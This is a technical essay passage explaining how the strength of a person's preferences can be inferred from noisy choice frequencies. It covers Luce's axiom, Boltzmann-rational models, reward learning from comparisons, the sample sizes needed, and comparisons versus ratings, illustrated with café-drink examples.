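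Davidson and Marschak also assume that p(a,b) and p(b,a) add up to 1, which an experimenter can ensure by insisting on a choice, and that no frequency is exactly 0 or 1. Under these conditions, there is a utility function whose differences have the same order as the choice frequencies. Any other such function differs from it only in its zero and unit, which makes it an interval scale in Stevens's terms.

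If u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as u(c) − u(d), then rearranging the inequality shows that u(a) − u(c) is at least as large as u(b) − u(d). A chooser whose frequencies follow utility differences must therefore satisfy the quadruple condition. The distracted customer violates it. Suppose she ranks water below cocoa. She chooses tea over cocoa as often as coffee over water, so the condition requires her to choose tea over coffee at least as often as cocoa over water. But she chooses tea over coffee 20% of the time and cocoa over water 80% of the time.

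Some choosers fail the condition even though their errors become rarer as the gap grows. Ryan constructs one who tells options apart more reliably when the better one is very good. Four of the options have values of 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0 on the scale Ryan uses to build the example. The person picks the first over the second 56.25% of the time and the third over the fourth 56.25% of the time. By the quadruple condition, the first should then beat the third exactly as often as the second beats the fourth, but the frequencies are 75% and 83.5%. No assignment of utilities, with any rising curve, can produce all four frequencies. For the inference to work, how often a person makes mistakes must therefore depend only on the difference in utility between the options.

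Solvability requires a rich set of options, which lets the observer measure utilities without assuming a curve. Suppose the café can mix a mild coffee bean with a bitter one in any proportion, and the customer prefers milder blends but doesn't always pick them. The observer sets the utility of the bitter bean at 0 and the mild bean at 1, then looks for a blend that the customer chooses over the bitter bean as often as they choose the mild bean over the blend. Davidson and Marschak call such an option a stochastic midpoint. Equal frequencies mean equal gaps in utility, so the blend's utility must be one half. The observer can then find the midpoints of the two halves, then of the quarters, until the scale is as fine as the data allow.

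Once the scale exists, the observer can use it to find the curve's shape. Suppose the mild bean beats the midpoint 70% of the time. The logistic curve then predicts that it will beat the bitter bean 84.5% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 85.3%. Debreu's method works with either figure, or with 80% or 90%, and the observer records whichever one occurs as the height of the curve at a gap of 1.

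Lotteries also provide intermediate options. If the customer weighs outcomes by their probabilities, a ticket with an even chance of coffee or tea lies halfway between them, so she should choose coffee over the ticket as often as she chooses the ticket over tea. Ryan proves that a general version of this requirement, called stochastic symmetry, separates models based on utility differences from looser ones in which the utilities affect choice in some other way. Ryan also describes a 1998 experiment by Loomes and Sugden that firmly rejected the combination of expected utility (weighing outcomes by their probabilities) and errors that depend on utility differences. That result alone doesn't show which assumption is wrong, but if the combination failed in an experiment where stochastic symmetry held, the wrong assumption would be expected utility.

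The theorem excludes frequencies of 0 and 1, which is a serious restriction. Davidson and Marschak point out that people will presumably always take six cents over five, and always take a large sum over nothing. If equal frequencies meant equal gaps here, one extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum. They quote an old psychophysics adage that makes an exception for differences "noticed always or never", but they do not work out how to build it into the axioms. Increasing amounts of a single good are therefore a poor choice for the rich set, although they are the easiest options to produce.

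### What a short menu leaves open

A real menu may have only three drinks and no blends. Davidson and Marschak show that for exactly three options, a suitable utility function exists if and only if the frequencies satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. Suppose the customer chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time and tea over cocoa 60% of the time. If she chose coffee over cocoa only 70% of the time, her choices would violate the condition, and the observer could reject every rising curve. A frequency of 82% would count against the logistic and normal curves, which predict about 86%, but some other curve would fit.

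If the three frequencies pass, they determine rather little. With cocoa's utility fixed at 0 and coffee's at 1, tea's must be between 0 and one half, because she picks coffee over tea more often than tea over cocoa, which puts tea closer to cocoa. The logistic curve places tea at 0.23, which makes the gap between tea and coffee 3.42 times the gap between cocoa and tea. The ordering alone shows only that the first gap is larger, and the factor could be 1.01 or 100.

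Adding options narrows the range of possible utilities. Suppose the café adds chai, which the customer ranks between coffee and tea, and she picks coffee over chai and chai over tea more often than she picks tea over cocoa. The gap from tea to coffee is then more than twice the gap from cocoa to tea, so tea's utility must be below one third. Four drinks give six pairs to put in order and ten drinks give 45, and each new comparison can rule out more utilities. On these larger menus, the quadruple condition is no longer a complete test. Davidson and Marschak note that even for fairly small finite sets, the existence of a utility function implies more than that condition, so the observer must check whether the whole system of inequalities has a solution.

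An observer who doesn't want to assume a particular curve can use Debreu's method, but it needs many closely spaced options and enough choices to establish that two frequencies are equal. The Bradley–Terry model can give an answer from two frequencies because it assumes a logistic curve, which replaces the information that the other options would have provided.

### The axioms behind the Boltzmann form

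The best-known argument for the logistic curve in particular is Luce's axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu. The axiom is now usually called independence from irrelevant alternatives. The customer who chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time and tea over cocoa 60% of the time has Luce values of 6 for coffee, 1.5 for tea and 1 for cocoa. Offered all three, she should choose coffee 70.6% of the time, tea 17.6% and cocoa 11.8%. The odds of tea against cocoa are still 1.5, the same as when those were her only options.

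Luce's axiom leads to the logistic curve because of how odds multiply. When any chooser, however erratic, picks from a menu of three drinks, coffee's odds against cocoa equal coffee's odds against tea multiplied by tea's odds against cocoa, because tea's probability cancels. The axiom requires the odds to be the same when the drinks are offered in pairs, so the pairwise odds must multiply too. The test with three options therefore tests the axiom, even if the observer never offers more than two drinks at once. A frequency of 95.4% instead of 94.1% would be a small violation.

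Inferring utilities from odds requires the two axioms from which Pitis derives the exponential, namely that the odds depend only on the difference in utility and that they favour the option with higher utility. Pitis starts with utilities already fixed by choices between lotteries, so the first axiom is a substantive claim about how two kinds of choice relate. An observer who has only choice frequencies can't check that claim, because any chooser who obeys Luce's axiom will satisfy both of Pitis's if the observer defines utility as the logarithm of the Luce value.

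Pitis contrasts the Boltzmann form with ε-greedy, a rule computer scientists often use to make a program explore. The program takes its favourite option most of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the options. If it picks at random 40% of the time, it chooses the better of any two options 80% of the time, like the distracted customer. Suppose it prefers tea to cocoa. Offered only those two, it picks tea with odds of 4. If we add coffee, its favourite, it picks coffee 73.3% of the time and the other two 13.3% each. The odds of tea against cocoa fall to 1, so its choices no longer show that it prefers tea to cocoa.

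Yellott reaches the same form from Thurstone's model. If the impressions follow a double exponential distribution, a skewed bell curve also known as the Gumbel distribution, the model makes the same predictions as Luce's axiom on menus of every size. With pairs alone, other distributions work too, since only the difference between two impressions has to follow the logistic curve. Once the data include menus of three, only the double exponential works. Yellott conjectured that choices from menus of three would determine the shape of any other error distribution as well. That conjecture was false, though the result for the double exponential still holds. A later note by Yellott gives two distributions of different shapes that make identical predictions for all choices among three options.

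Yellott also looked for a weaker principle that would lead to Luce's axiom. If a person can take one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, her chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same when she is offered ten identical servings of each and can still take only one. Within Thurstone's model with independent impressions, only the double exponential distribution guarantees this, and Luce's axiom follows.

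### The red bus and the blue bus

The principle is persuasive because it multiplies every option by the same number. Luce's axiom also covers menus on which only one option has a duplicate, where its prediction is strange. Suppose a commuter chooses between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour, which he doesn't care about. The odds of car against red bus must stay at 1, and the odds of red bus against blue bus are also 1, so the axiom predicts that he will take each of the three a third of the time. He would drive on a third of his journeys instead of half, although the blue bus offers him nothing that the red one didn't.

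The commuter would much more plausibly keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of car against red bus would then rise from 1 to 2. An observer who fitted the Boltzmann model to the three-way choices, with β at 1, would conclude that the commuter prefers the car to the red bus by ln 2, or 0.693. But the pairwise choices had shown no preference, and nothing about the car, the red bus or the commuter has changed. Pitis therefore recommends the axiom for options that are truly independent and warns that it fails for similar ones.

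An observer can avoid this mistake by offering only pairs, although similarity can distort pairwise frequencies in other ways. The other remedy is to drop the assumption that errors are independent. In Thurstone's model, if the commuter's impressions of the two buses rise and fall almost perfectly together, he in effect compares the car with buses in general, and the model predicts the plausible split of half for the car and a quarter for each bus. But the gap between his impressions of the two buses then varies far less than the gap between his impressions of either bus and the car. A slightly better seat on the blue bus could make him choose it over the red one 80% of the time, while the blue bus would need a much larger advantage to be chosen over the car that often.

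## What is lost by assuming a perfectly rational person

An observer who doesn't want to choose a link function can assume that the person makes no mistakes. If that is true, the observer has to ask about something other than sure things to learn how strongly she prefers one option to another. If she does make mistakes, her choices contain that information, but an observer who assumes perfect rationality can't use it and may not be able to make sense of the choices at all.

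### A person who never errs

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares a perfectly rational chooser with a Boltzmann-rational one in a decision between two actions. The first action is worth θ, a whole number between 1 and some known maximum, and the second is worth 0. An observer wants to find out what θ is. A perfectly rational person takes the first action every time, whatever θ is. The observer already knew that the first action was better, so he learns nothing by watching her.

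A Boltzmann-rational person takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)). If β is 1 and θ can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, the four probabilities are 73.1%, 88.1%, 95.3% and 98.2%. No two are equal, so an observer who knows β and the exact probability can work out θ. Chan and colleagues measure how informative behaviour is by its mutual information with the reward, which is the amount by which the behaviour reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward. If the four values are equally likely, the observer starts with two bits of uncertainty, and the Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour removes both while the rational person's removes neither. The same contrast holds however many values θ can take.

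"Behaviour" here means the full choice probabilities, which nobody observes directly. A single choice by the Boltzmann-rational person removes only about 0.07 of the two bits of uncertainty. With a longer list of values, the probabilities of choosing the better action get very close to each other near 100%. She takes the worse action about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and about once in 22,000 if θ is 10, so telling the two apart would take a very long time. The perfectly rational person's choices reveal so little partly because the observer already knows which action is better. If θ could have been negative, her first choice would have revealed its sign.

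*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison for sequences of actions. In this paper, a person compares fragments of behaviour, such as two short recordings of a robot moving around a house. Each step in a fragment takes the robot from one situation to another and earns a reward. The value of the fragment is the sum of these rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of γ, which lies between 0 and 1.

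If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β, comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every step the robot could take, but not of impossible steps, such as driving through a wall. The person can compare a one-step fragment with an empty fragment, which has a value of 0. The step's reward is then the log-odds of preferring it, divided by β. For example, if β is 1 and the person prefers driving across the flower bed to taking no step 20% of the time, that step has a reward of −1.386.

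The empty fragment serves as the zero point, as "no drink" did in the café example. If the person compares only complete histories, from the robot's starting point onwards, the observer has no zero point and cannot detect a change to the rewards that adds the same constant to the value of every history.

Comparisons without noise determine less about a person's rewards than noisy ones do. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which of two fragments is better, so noiseless comparisons can never determine the scale. In some environments, the scale is all that remains unknown. Skalse and colleagues give an example with a single situation and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Taking the first action twice is also worth 1 + γ, so an error-free person is indifferent between that and taking the second action once. Any other ratio of rewards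 would break the tie, so the indifference determines the ratio.

In other environments, noiseless comparisons cannot rule out any increasing transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues prove this with an environment that has only one positive reward, which such a transformation can only rescale. The loss is clearer with three positive rewards. Suppose a traveller makes one trip, by direct train, one-change train or coach, and nothing of value happens afterwards. Rewards of 10, 9 and 1 produce the same ranking as rewards of 10, 2 and 1, and in both cases every trip is better than staying at home. Because there are no sequences of trips to compare, the two cases could not be distinguished even with unlimited error-free answers. A Boltzmann-rational traveller with a β of 1, however, would choose the direct train over the one-change train 73.1% of the time in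 the first case and 99.97% of the time in the second.

The observer learns more from a noisy person partly because the observer is assumed to know β. If β is unknown, Boltzmann-rational comparisons also fail to determine the scale, and in the environment with two actions they determine no more than noiseless ones. The observer would still learn more from the traveller's noisy choices than from her error-free ones, because β cancels out of the ratio of the gaps.

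Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data, in which the person compares each pair of fragments often enough to reveal the exact frequency of each choice. They also warn that their results for noisy comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", and that many other kinds of noise would reveal no cardinal information. The distracted customer's constant error rate is one of those kinds. The same proof would work without the logistic curve if the observer knew that the person's errors followed the normal curve, or any other curve that always rises, and used that curve in place of the log-odds.

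### One contrary choice

The problem changes if the person makes mistakes but a program assumes that she doesn't. The café customer has chosen coffee eighty times and tea twenty times. If she preferred coffee and never made a mistake, she would never have chosen tea, so the teas rule out a preference for coffee. The coffees rule out a preference for tea in the same way. If the program considers only these two hypotheses and weighs them by how probable they make the data, it has to divide zero by zero. If it also allows for exact indifference, with each drink equally likely, it must conclude that she doesn't care which drink she gets, because no other hypothesis is left. It would reach the same conclusion from 99 coffees and one tea.

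Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study programs that infer rewards from a person's behaviour using a wrong model of how the person acts. They call a model robust to an error only if, among other conditions, the person never does anything the model treats as impossible. Without this condition, the inferred rewards would depend on details of the program that the model doesn't specify.

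The Boltzmann model has less trouble here because it gives every action some probability. A person who never took one of the actions would still contradict it, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible programs to treat that action as a very rare one. (The estimated gap may then grow without limit.)

A programmer can remove the contradiction by keeping only the majority choice for each pair of options. The program then has a consistent ranking, but it records a customer who picks coffee 51% of the time the same way as one who picks it 99% of the time.

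Majorities are useful to a program that needs only the ranking. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, point out that taking the majority of repeated comparisons makes the answer almost error-free, as long as each response is right with at least some fixed probability above one half. If a customer chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time, coffee will win the majority in about 98% of batches of nine choices. For a customer who chooses coffee 60% of the time, it takes batches of 99 to reach about the same figure. The majorities are more reliable than single choices because they leave out how often each customer chose tea, but that frequency was the evidence of how strongly the customer preferred coffee.

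### A decision that the ranking cannot settle

A program that only has to copy a perfectly rational person in unchanged circumstances does not need to know how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Chan and colleagues make this point, then show that this information can matter when the circumstances change. In their example, the person always chooses an action with a reward of θ over one with a reward of −1. The program later has to choose between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives θ with probability 2/7 and −1 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if θ is 3 or more, but not if it is 1 or 2. The person behaves the same way in every case, so the program cannot tell from that behaviour whether to gamble.

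Suppose a café customer picks coffee over tea 80% of the time and tea over cocoa 60% of the time. One morning, a program that orders for her can either get her tea for certain or order from another branch that will send coffee or cocoa with equal probability.

If the program has kept only her majority choices, it can rank the three drinks for her but can't choose between tea and the lottery. Their utilities could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. The lottery would be worth 5 on average in both cases, but tea would be worth 9 in the first and 1 in the second. A program that assumed the utilities were evenly spaced would value tea and the lottery equally, whatever her choice frequencies had been.

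An observer who assumes the Bradley–Terry model and averages its utilities can determine the preference from the frequencies. The table sets cocoa's utility at 0 and β at 1, and also shows the result of swapping the two frequencies.

| Coffee over tea | Tea over cocoa | Utility of coffee | Utility of tea | Average utility of the lottery | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.792 | 0.405 | 0.896 | Lottery |
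| 60% | 80% | 1.792 | 1.386 | 0.896 | Tea |

The majority choices are the same in both rows, so a program that kept only those would give the same answer for both and be wrong for one of them. That mistake would leave her worse off by 0.490/β, about a third of the larger gap.

As with the two trips, the program's answer depends only on which gap is larger, so it is the same for every positive β and every rising link function. For lotteries with other odds, the shape of the curve matters. The customer should switch from tea to the lottery at a 22.6% chance of coffee under the logistic curve and at 23.1% under the normal curve.

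Both rows also assume that the program should average the utilities u rather than the valuations w, which Luce's model raises to a power. In the second row, if β is one half, setting cocoa's valuation to 1 makes tea's 16 and coffee's 36. The lottery then averages 18.5 and beats tea, so averaging valuations would change the program's answer even though her choices stayed the same. In the first row, the lottery wins for every positive β whether the program averages u or w, although a customer who disliked risk for its own sake might still want the tea.

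Even when no outcome is uncertain, a ranking can be too little information if one decision has to serve several occasions. Chen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of simple functions, which can be adapted to the café. Suppose the owner is thinking of making the coffee slightly stronger every morning. One customer is tired on half of her mornings and rested on the other half. Each unit of extra strength is worth 3 to her when she is tired and −1 when she is rested, so she gains 1 per unit on average. A second customer, also tired half the time, gains 1 per unit when tired and loses 3 when rested, so she loses 1 on average. If neither ever errs, both choose the stronger coffee whenever they are tired and the weaker whenever they are rested, so the owner cannot learn from any number of their choices which customer would welcome the change.

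If the customers err along a smooth curve, their choices do differ. With the logistic curve, a β of 1 and a change of 0.1 units, the first customer picks the stronger coffee on 57.4% of tired mornings and 47.5% of rested ones, or 52.5% overall. The second picks it 47.5% of the time overall. Chen and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the overall frequency moves away from one half in proportion to the average benefit. The owner doesn't need to know the curve, as long as it is equally steep at zero on every kind of morning. But the change has to be small, because with a change of 10 units both customers would almost never err, and both overall frequencies would return to almost exactly 50%.

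### Asking about lotteries

An observer can still learn the relative sizes of a perfectly rational customer's gaps by asking her about something other than sure things. The price method from the café works on her, since she will switch from coffee to tea when the discount on tea passes 40 pence. Lotteries work too, and they don't require a second good such as money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences between lotteries are consistent in certain ways, she chooses as if she were maximising an average utility. Those preferences determine the utilities except for their zero and unit.

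Suppose a customer who never errs has the utilities in the first row of the table. The observer offers her a choice between tea for certain and a lottery that gives coffee with some probability and cocoa otherwise. When the chance of coffee is 0% she will take the tea, and when it is 100% she will take the lottery, so she switches somewhere in between. The observer starts at 50% and halves the remaining range with each question.

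| Chance of coffee | Her choice | Where she must switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (50%) | Lottery | 0% to 50% |
| 1/4 (25%) | Lottery | 0% to 25% |
| 1/8 (12.5%) | Tea | 12.5% to 25% |
| 3/16 (18.8%) | Tea | 18.8% to 25% |
| 7/32 (21.9%) | Tea | 21.9% to 25% |
| 15/64 (23.4%) | Lottery | 21.9% to 23.4% |
| 29/128 (22.7%) | Lottery | 21.9% to 22.7% |

After seven answers, the observer knows her switching point to within 1/128. The gap between coffee and tea must be between 3.41 and 3.57 times the gap between tea and cocoa, and the true figure is 3.42. An eighth question would halve the range again.

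Errors make this procedure worse. A Boltzmann-rational customer with the same utilities and a β of 1 would answer the opening question wrongly 38% of the time, because the lottery is only 0.490 better than tea. On each of the other six questions, she would be wrong between 45% and 50% of the time. The observer would have to repeat every question many times to learn what the error-free customer reveals in one answer. Mistakes therefore help the observer when the customer chooses between fixed drinks, because they are then the only evidence of strength, but they hinder the observer who can adjust a lottery until she switches.

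Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sequences of actions. Suppose an error-free person compares lotteries over complete histories and prefers the one with the higher average value. Her preferences determine the rewards of all the steps the robot could reach, except for their scale and changes that add the same constant to the value of every history. Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete histories leave the same constant undetermined, but they also determine the scale if the observer knows β. If β is unknown, the two kinds of data identify exactly the same things.

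An observer who uses lotteries must assume something about the customer's attitude to risk instead of about her errors. If she dislikes risk for its own sake, she will require a higher chance of coffee before she gives up the tea, and the observer will overestimate how close tea comes to coffee in value. The observer must also be able to ask her about lotteries, since a café's sales records contain hardly any. Many everyday decisions involve chance, such as whether to leave early for a train, but an observer seldom knows what probabilities the person had in mind.

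The way a person judges what she sees can also turn an ordinary comparison into a question about a lottery. Researchers usually assume that people judge a fragment of behaviour by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that, under this assumption, even unlimited comparisons by an error-free person can fail to identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. A person who judges by the sum of rewards would also approve of buying a lottery ticket that happened to win, even if buying it was a bad decision.

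Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a fragment by its regret, which is how far its actions fell short of the best ones available. If an error-free person judges by regret, her comparison of two actions taken in the same situation shows which was the better decision, even when both had uncertain results, because regret averages over the possible outcomes. Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a simulated grid world, and regret predicted them better than total reward did. But that task involved no chance, so it didn't test whether people ignore luck when they compare gambles.

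### People whose mistakes follow a bias

Mistakes other than Boltzmann errors can also reveal what a person wants. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrational people and measured how well a program could infer their rewards. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they couldn't have checked the program's answers.

One kind was Boltzmann-rational. The others had systematic biases:

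- an illusion of control, which makes random events seem more predictable than they are, or less so at some settings
- optimism or pessimism about how random events will turn out
- a distorted view of gains and losses, modelled on prospect theory
- a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment
- three forms of short-sightedness, namely heavy discounting of the future, planning only a few steps ahead, and hyperbolic discounting, in which a person discounts the near future much more steeply than the distant future

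The main experiment used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues gave the program her exact bias and its strength, along with 3, 15 or 30 steps of her behavior. The program used Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of each reward function, and they scored it by the probability it assigned to the true one.

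The program had more trouble inferring the preferences of many biased people than those of a perfectly rational person, especially when the bias was extreme. But with enough steps, it did better with biased people than with the rational person for at least one strength of every bias except the prospect-theory one. With 30 steps, the most informative people were those with a certain degree of optimism, followed by those with a distorted sense of control and then by Boltzmann-rational people with a β of 10.

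The optimists' choices revealed more about their rewards than a rational person's did, because the optimists' behaviour changed when their rewards changed. This was true even though their mistakes were not random errors that become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains two prizes and some holes, where the person occasionally slips sideways. Near a hole, a rational person moves away from it whichever prize is larger. An optimist expects not to slip and heads for the larger prize, so her direction shows which prize is larger.

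The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge between two cars, and a program must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping to a target speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the program gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.386, because the driver merged in much the same way for all four weights. It gained 0.696 units when the driver planned only three steps ahead, since that driver would leave the road to overtake if the weight was large enough.

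In all these comparisons, Chan and colleagues gave the program the correct model of the person's bias. They also tested a program that assumed Boltzmann errors with a β of 10 when the person had one of the other biases. This wrong assumption worsened the program's inferences far more than any difference between the biases did. The program could give the true reward function less probability than it had before seeing any behaviour.

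In the grid world, a person who plans no more than four steps ahead goes to the nearer prize because the farther one is beyond that range. A program that assumes Boltzmann errors treats her as having considered both prizes, so it infers that the nearer one is worth almost as much to her as the farther one, or more. Because her mistake is systematic, further observation only raises the probability the program assigns to this conclusion.

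The model of the bias didn't have to be exact. A program that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. A program that modeled a short planning horizon as heavy discounting, or the reverse, also did better. But these tests used simulated people, each with a single bias, in small artificial worlds. Real people have several biases at once, and Chan and colleagues say studies with real people are still needed.

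Skalse and Abate explain mathematically why the Boltzmann assumption works for some people and fails for others. They set two standards for a program that learns from a person's behaviour. The easier one is to learn a reward function that ranks the truly best behaviour first. A program that assumes Boltzmann errors meets it whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. The stricter standard is to rank all possible ways of behaving correctly, which the same program can do only if its model of the person is right in everything except the value of β. A program that assumes perfect rationality meets either standard only if its model of the person is exactly right, and except in the very simplest environment it can't meet the stricter one even when the person is perfectly rational.

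The distracted café customer orders the better drink on four mornings out of five. A program that assumed Boltzmann errors would misjudge how strongly she prefers one drink to another but would still order the right one. The short-sighted person in the grid most often walks towards the nearer prize even when the farther one is worth more to her, and the same program would keep sending her to the wrong place. Both guarantees apply only to the environment in which the program watched the person. If the café began offering lotteries, a program that had correctly learned the distracted customer's favourite drink could still choose the wrong lottery for her.

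## How many choices it takes, and what response times add

So far, we have assumed the observer knows each choice frequency exactly. A real observer sees a limited number of choices, so the customer's share of coffees on those mornings will differ by chance from her true frequency. The resulting error in the estimated strength of her preference is manageable when the preference is mild and very large when it is strong, but the observer can reduce it by also measuring how long she takes to choose.

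### The error in a log-odds estimate

If the customer's true frequency is p and the observer watches n independent choices, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in the frequency changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the log-odds:

1/√(np(1−p))

Suppose she chooses coffee eight times out of ten. The log odds are 1.386 with a standard error of 1/√1.6, or 0.79, so a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from −0.16 to 2.94. That puts the odds between about 0.85 and 19, so the observer can't be confident that she prefers coffee. The formula is rough for so few choices, and an exact calculation puts the upper end nearer 39. If she chooses coffee 80 times out of 100, the standard error falls to 0.25 and the interval for the odds narrows to between about 2.45 and 6.5. Halving that standard error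 would take 400 choices.

Ratios between gaps are even less certain. The customer who chose coffee over tea 80% of the time and tea over cocoa 60% of the time had a preference for coffee over tea 3.42 times as strong as the preference for tea over cocoa. With 100 choices for each pair, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.5 to about 260, because the gap between tea and cocoa could be almost zero. With 1,000 choices for each pair, it runs from 2.5 to 5.0. If an observer only needs to know which gap is larger, 100 choices per pair are enough.

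All these figures assume that each choice is independent of the last. If she tends to repeat yesterday's order, a hundred mornings contain less information than a hundred independent choices, and the true intervals are wider.

### Waiting for mistakes

For strong preferences, np(1−p) is roughly the expected number of times the person picks the worse option. With 100 choices at 80%, np(1−p) is 16. Reaching 16 takes about 1,600 choices if the true frequency is 99%, and about 16,000 if it is 99.9%, because in both cases the observer has to wait for the person to pick the worse option about 16 times. At one choice a day, 16,000 choices would take about 44 years.

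This standard requires the same absolute error at every frequency, which is stricter than some purposes need. An error of 0.25 is 18% of the gap at a frequency of 80% but only 4% of the gap at 99.9%. If the observer accepts an error of 18% of the gap at every frequency, the formula gives about 650 choices at 99.9%. But the customer will more likely than not make no mistakes in 650 choices, and the formula is then useless because the estimated log-odds are infinite.

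Analysts often handle this by replacing a frequency of 100% with 1 − 1/(2n). Ten coffees out of ten then count as 95%, with log-odds of 2.94, and 100 out of 100 count as 99.5%, with log-odds of 5.29. The estimate grows with the number of choices observed, even if the customer's preference stays the same. From 100 coffees out of 100, analysts can conclude with 95% confidence that her true frequency is at least 97% and the log-odds are at least 3.5.

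Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case error of any estimate is infinite unless the analyst can assume some limit on how far apart the options are. Their result holds for a broad class of link functions that includes the logistic and normal curves.

### Intermediate options

The observer can avoid the wait by measuring a large gap in steps. Suppose the customer picks fresh coffee over stale instant coffee 99.9% of the time, which gives odds of 999 to 1. The observer finds two drinks between them, spaced so that the customer picks each drink over the next about 91% of the time. The odds at each step are then about 10 to 1, and multiplying them across the three steps gives about 1,000 to 1.

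The errors of the three steps also add up, so the observer must measure each step more precisely than the whole gap. A standard error of 0.25 on the whole gap requires about 580 choices per step, or roughly 1,750 in total, instead of 16,000.

| Number of steps | Frequency at each step | Choices per step | Total choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 16,016 | 16,016 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 1,076 | 2,153 |
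| 3 | 90.9% | 581 | 1,742 |
| 4 | 84.9% | 499 | 1,997 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 719 | 7,194 |

Using too many steps wastes choices, because each step covers little of the gap but adds its own error. Steps are most efficient when the preferred option in each is chosen about 92% of the time, however large the whole gap is.

The method assumes that the gap between fresh coffee and stale instant is the sum of the gaps between neighbouring options, and that β is the same at every step. If the customer's errors followed the normal curve, three steps of 91% would imply that she picks the stale coffee about once in 32,000 choices, rather than the once in 1,000 implied by the logistic curve. But using steps makes the estimated size of the gap depend less on the choice of curve. As a multiple of the gap behind an 80% frequency, three steps of 91% give 4.98 under the logistic curve and 4.76 under the normal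 curve, while a direct frequency of 99.9% gives 4.98 under the logistic and 3.67 under the normal.

Gaps can't add up for someone whose preferences go in a circle, such as someone who truly prefers coffee to tea, tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee. Circular choices may be noise, but Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) developed a way to distinguish noise from genuine circular preferences using choice frequencies and response times. In two datasets, they found that a substantial proportion of circular choices reflected genuine preferences. An observer who relies on steps should therefore also offer some pairs that are two steps apart. If the gaps add up, the customer in the example should pick the better drink in those pairs 99% of the time.

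A chain of comparisons is also error-prone when the observer wants to measure many options at once, because an error in one link shifts the estimates for every option beyond it. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows that the guaranteed accuracy depends on how well the chosen pairs connect the whole set of options. For options of similar value, many overlapping comparisons work better than a single chain.

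### Comparing or scoring

The observer could instead ask the customer to rate each drink from 0 to 100. Ratings may seem bound to be more informative than choices, because a rating can take 101 values and a choice between two drinks only two. The observer could also work out the comparisons from the ratings, but not the reverse.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) describes seven experiments that undermine this argument. In each, the researchers randomly assigned 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, either to compare items in pairs or to give each item a number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons. The table shows the percentage of wrong comparisons for the five tasks with correct answers. For the two tasks without correct answers, taglines and search results, it shows how often people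 disagreed with each other.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
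| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons were more accurate and faster in every task. People evidently don't compare two items by privately scoring each one and picking the higher score, or the two columns of errors would match. But the advantage was smallest for taglines, the task most like expressing a preference. Part of the time saved may come from giving one answer per pair instead of two.

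A comparison conveys less than an accurate score, even if it is more reliable. Shah and colleagues derive a condition under which comparisons give a lower error overall. They assume that a score equals the item's true value plus a normal error with standard deviation σ_c, and that comparisons follow Thurstone's model with an error of standard deviation σ_o. If people give n scores spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is dσ_c²/n. If they instead make n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the error is between 0.0008κdσ_o²/n and 5dσ_o²/(κ²n). The term κ is p(1−p), where p is the probability of choosing the better of two items when the gap between them is the widest that could occur, so κ shrinks as preferences become stronger.

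Comparisons are certain to do better than scores if σ_o, the noise in a comparison, is less than κσ_c/√5, where σ_c is the noise in a score. Because κ is never more than one quarter, the noise in a comparison must be less than about a ninth of the noise in a score. By the lower bound, scores are certain to do better only if comparisons are more than 70 times as noisy as scores. The theorem doesn't settle which is better between these limits, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their bounds are loose.

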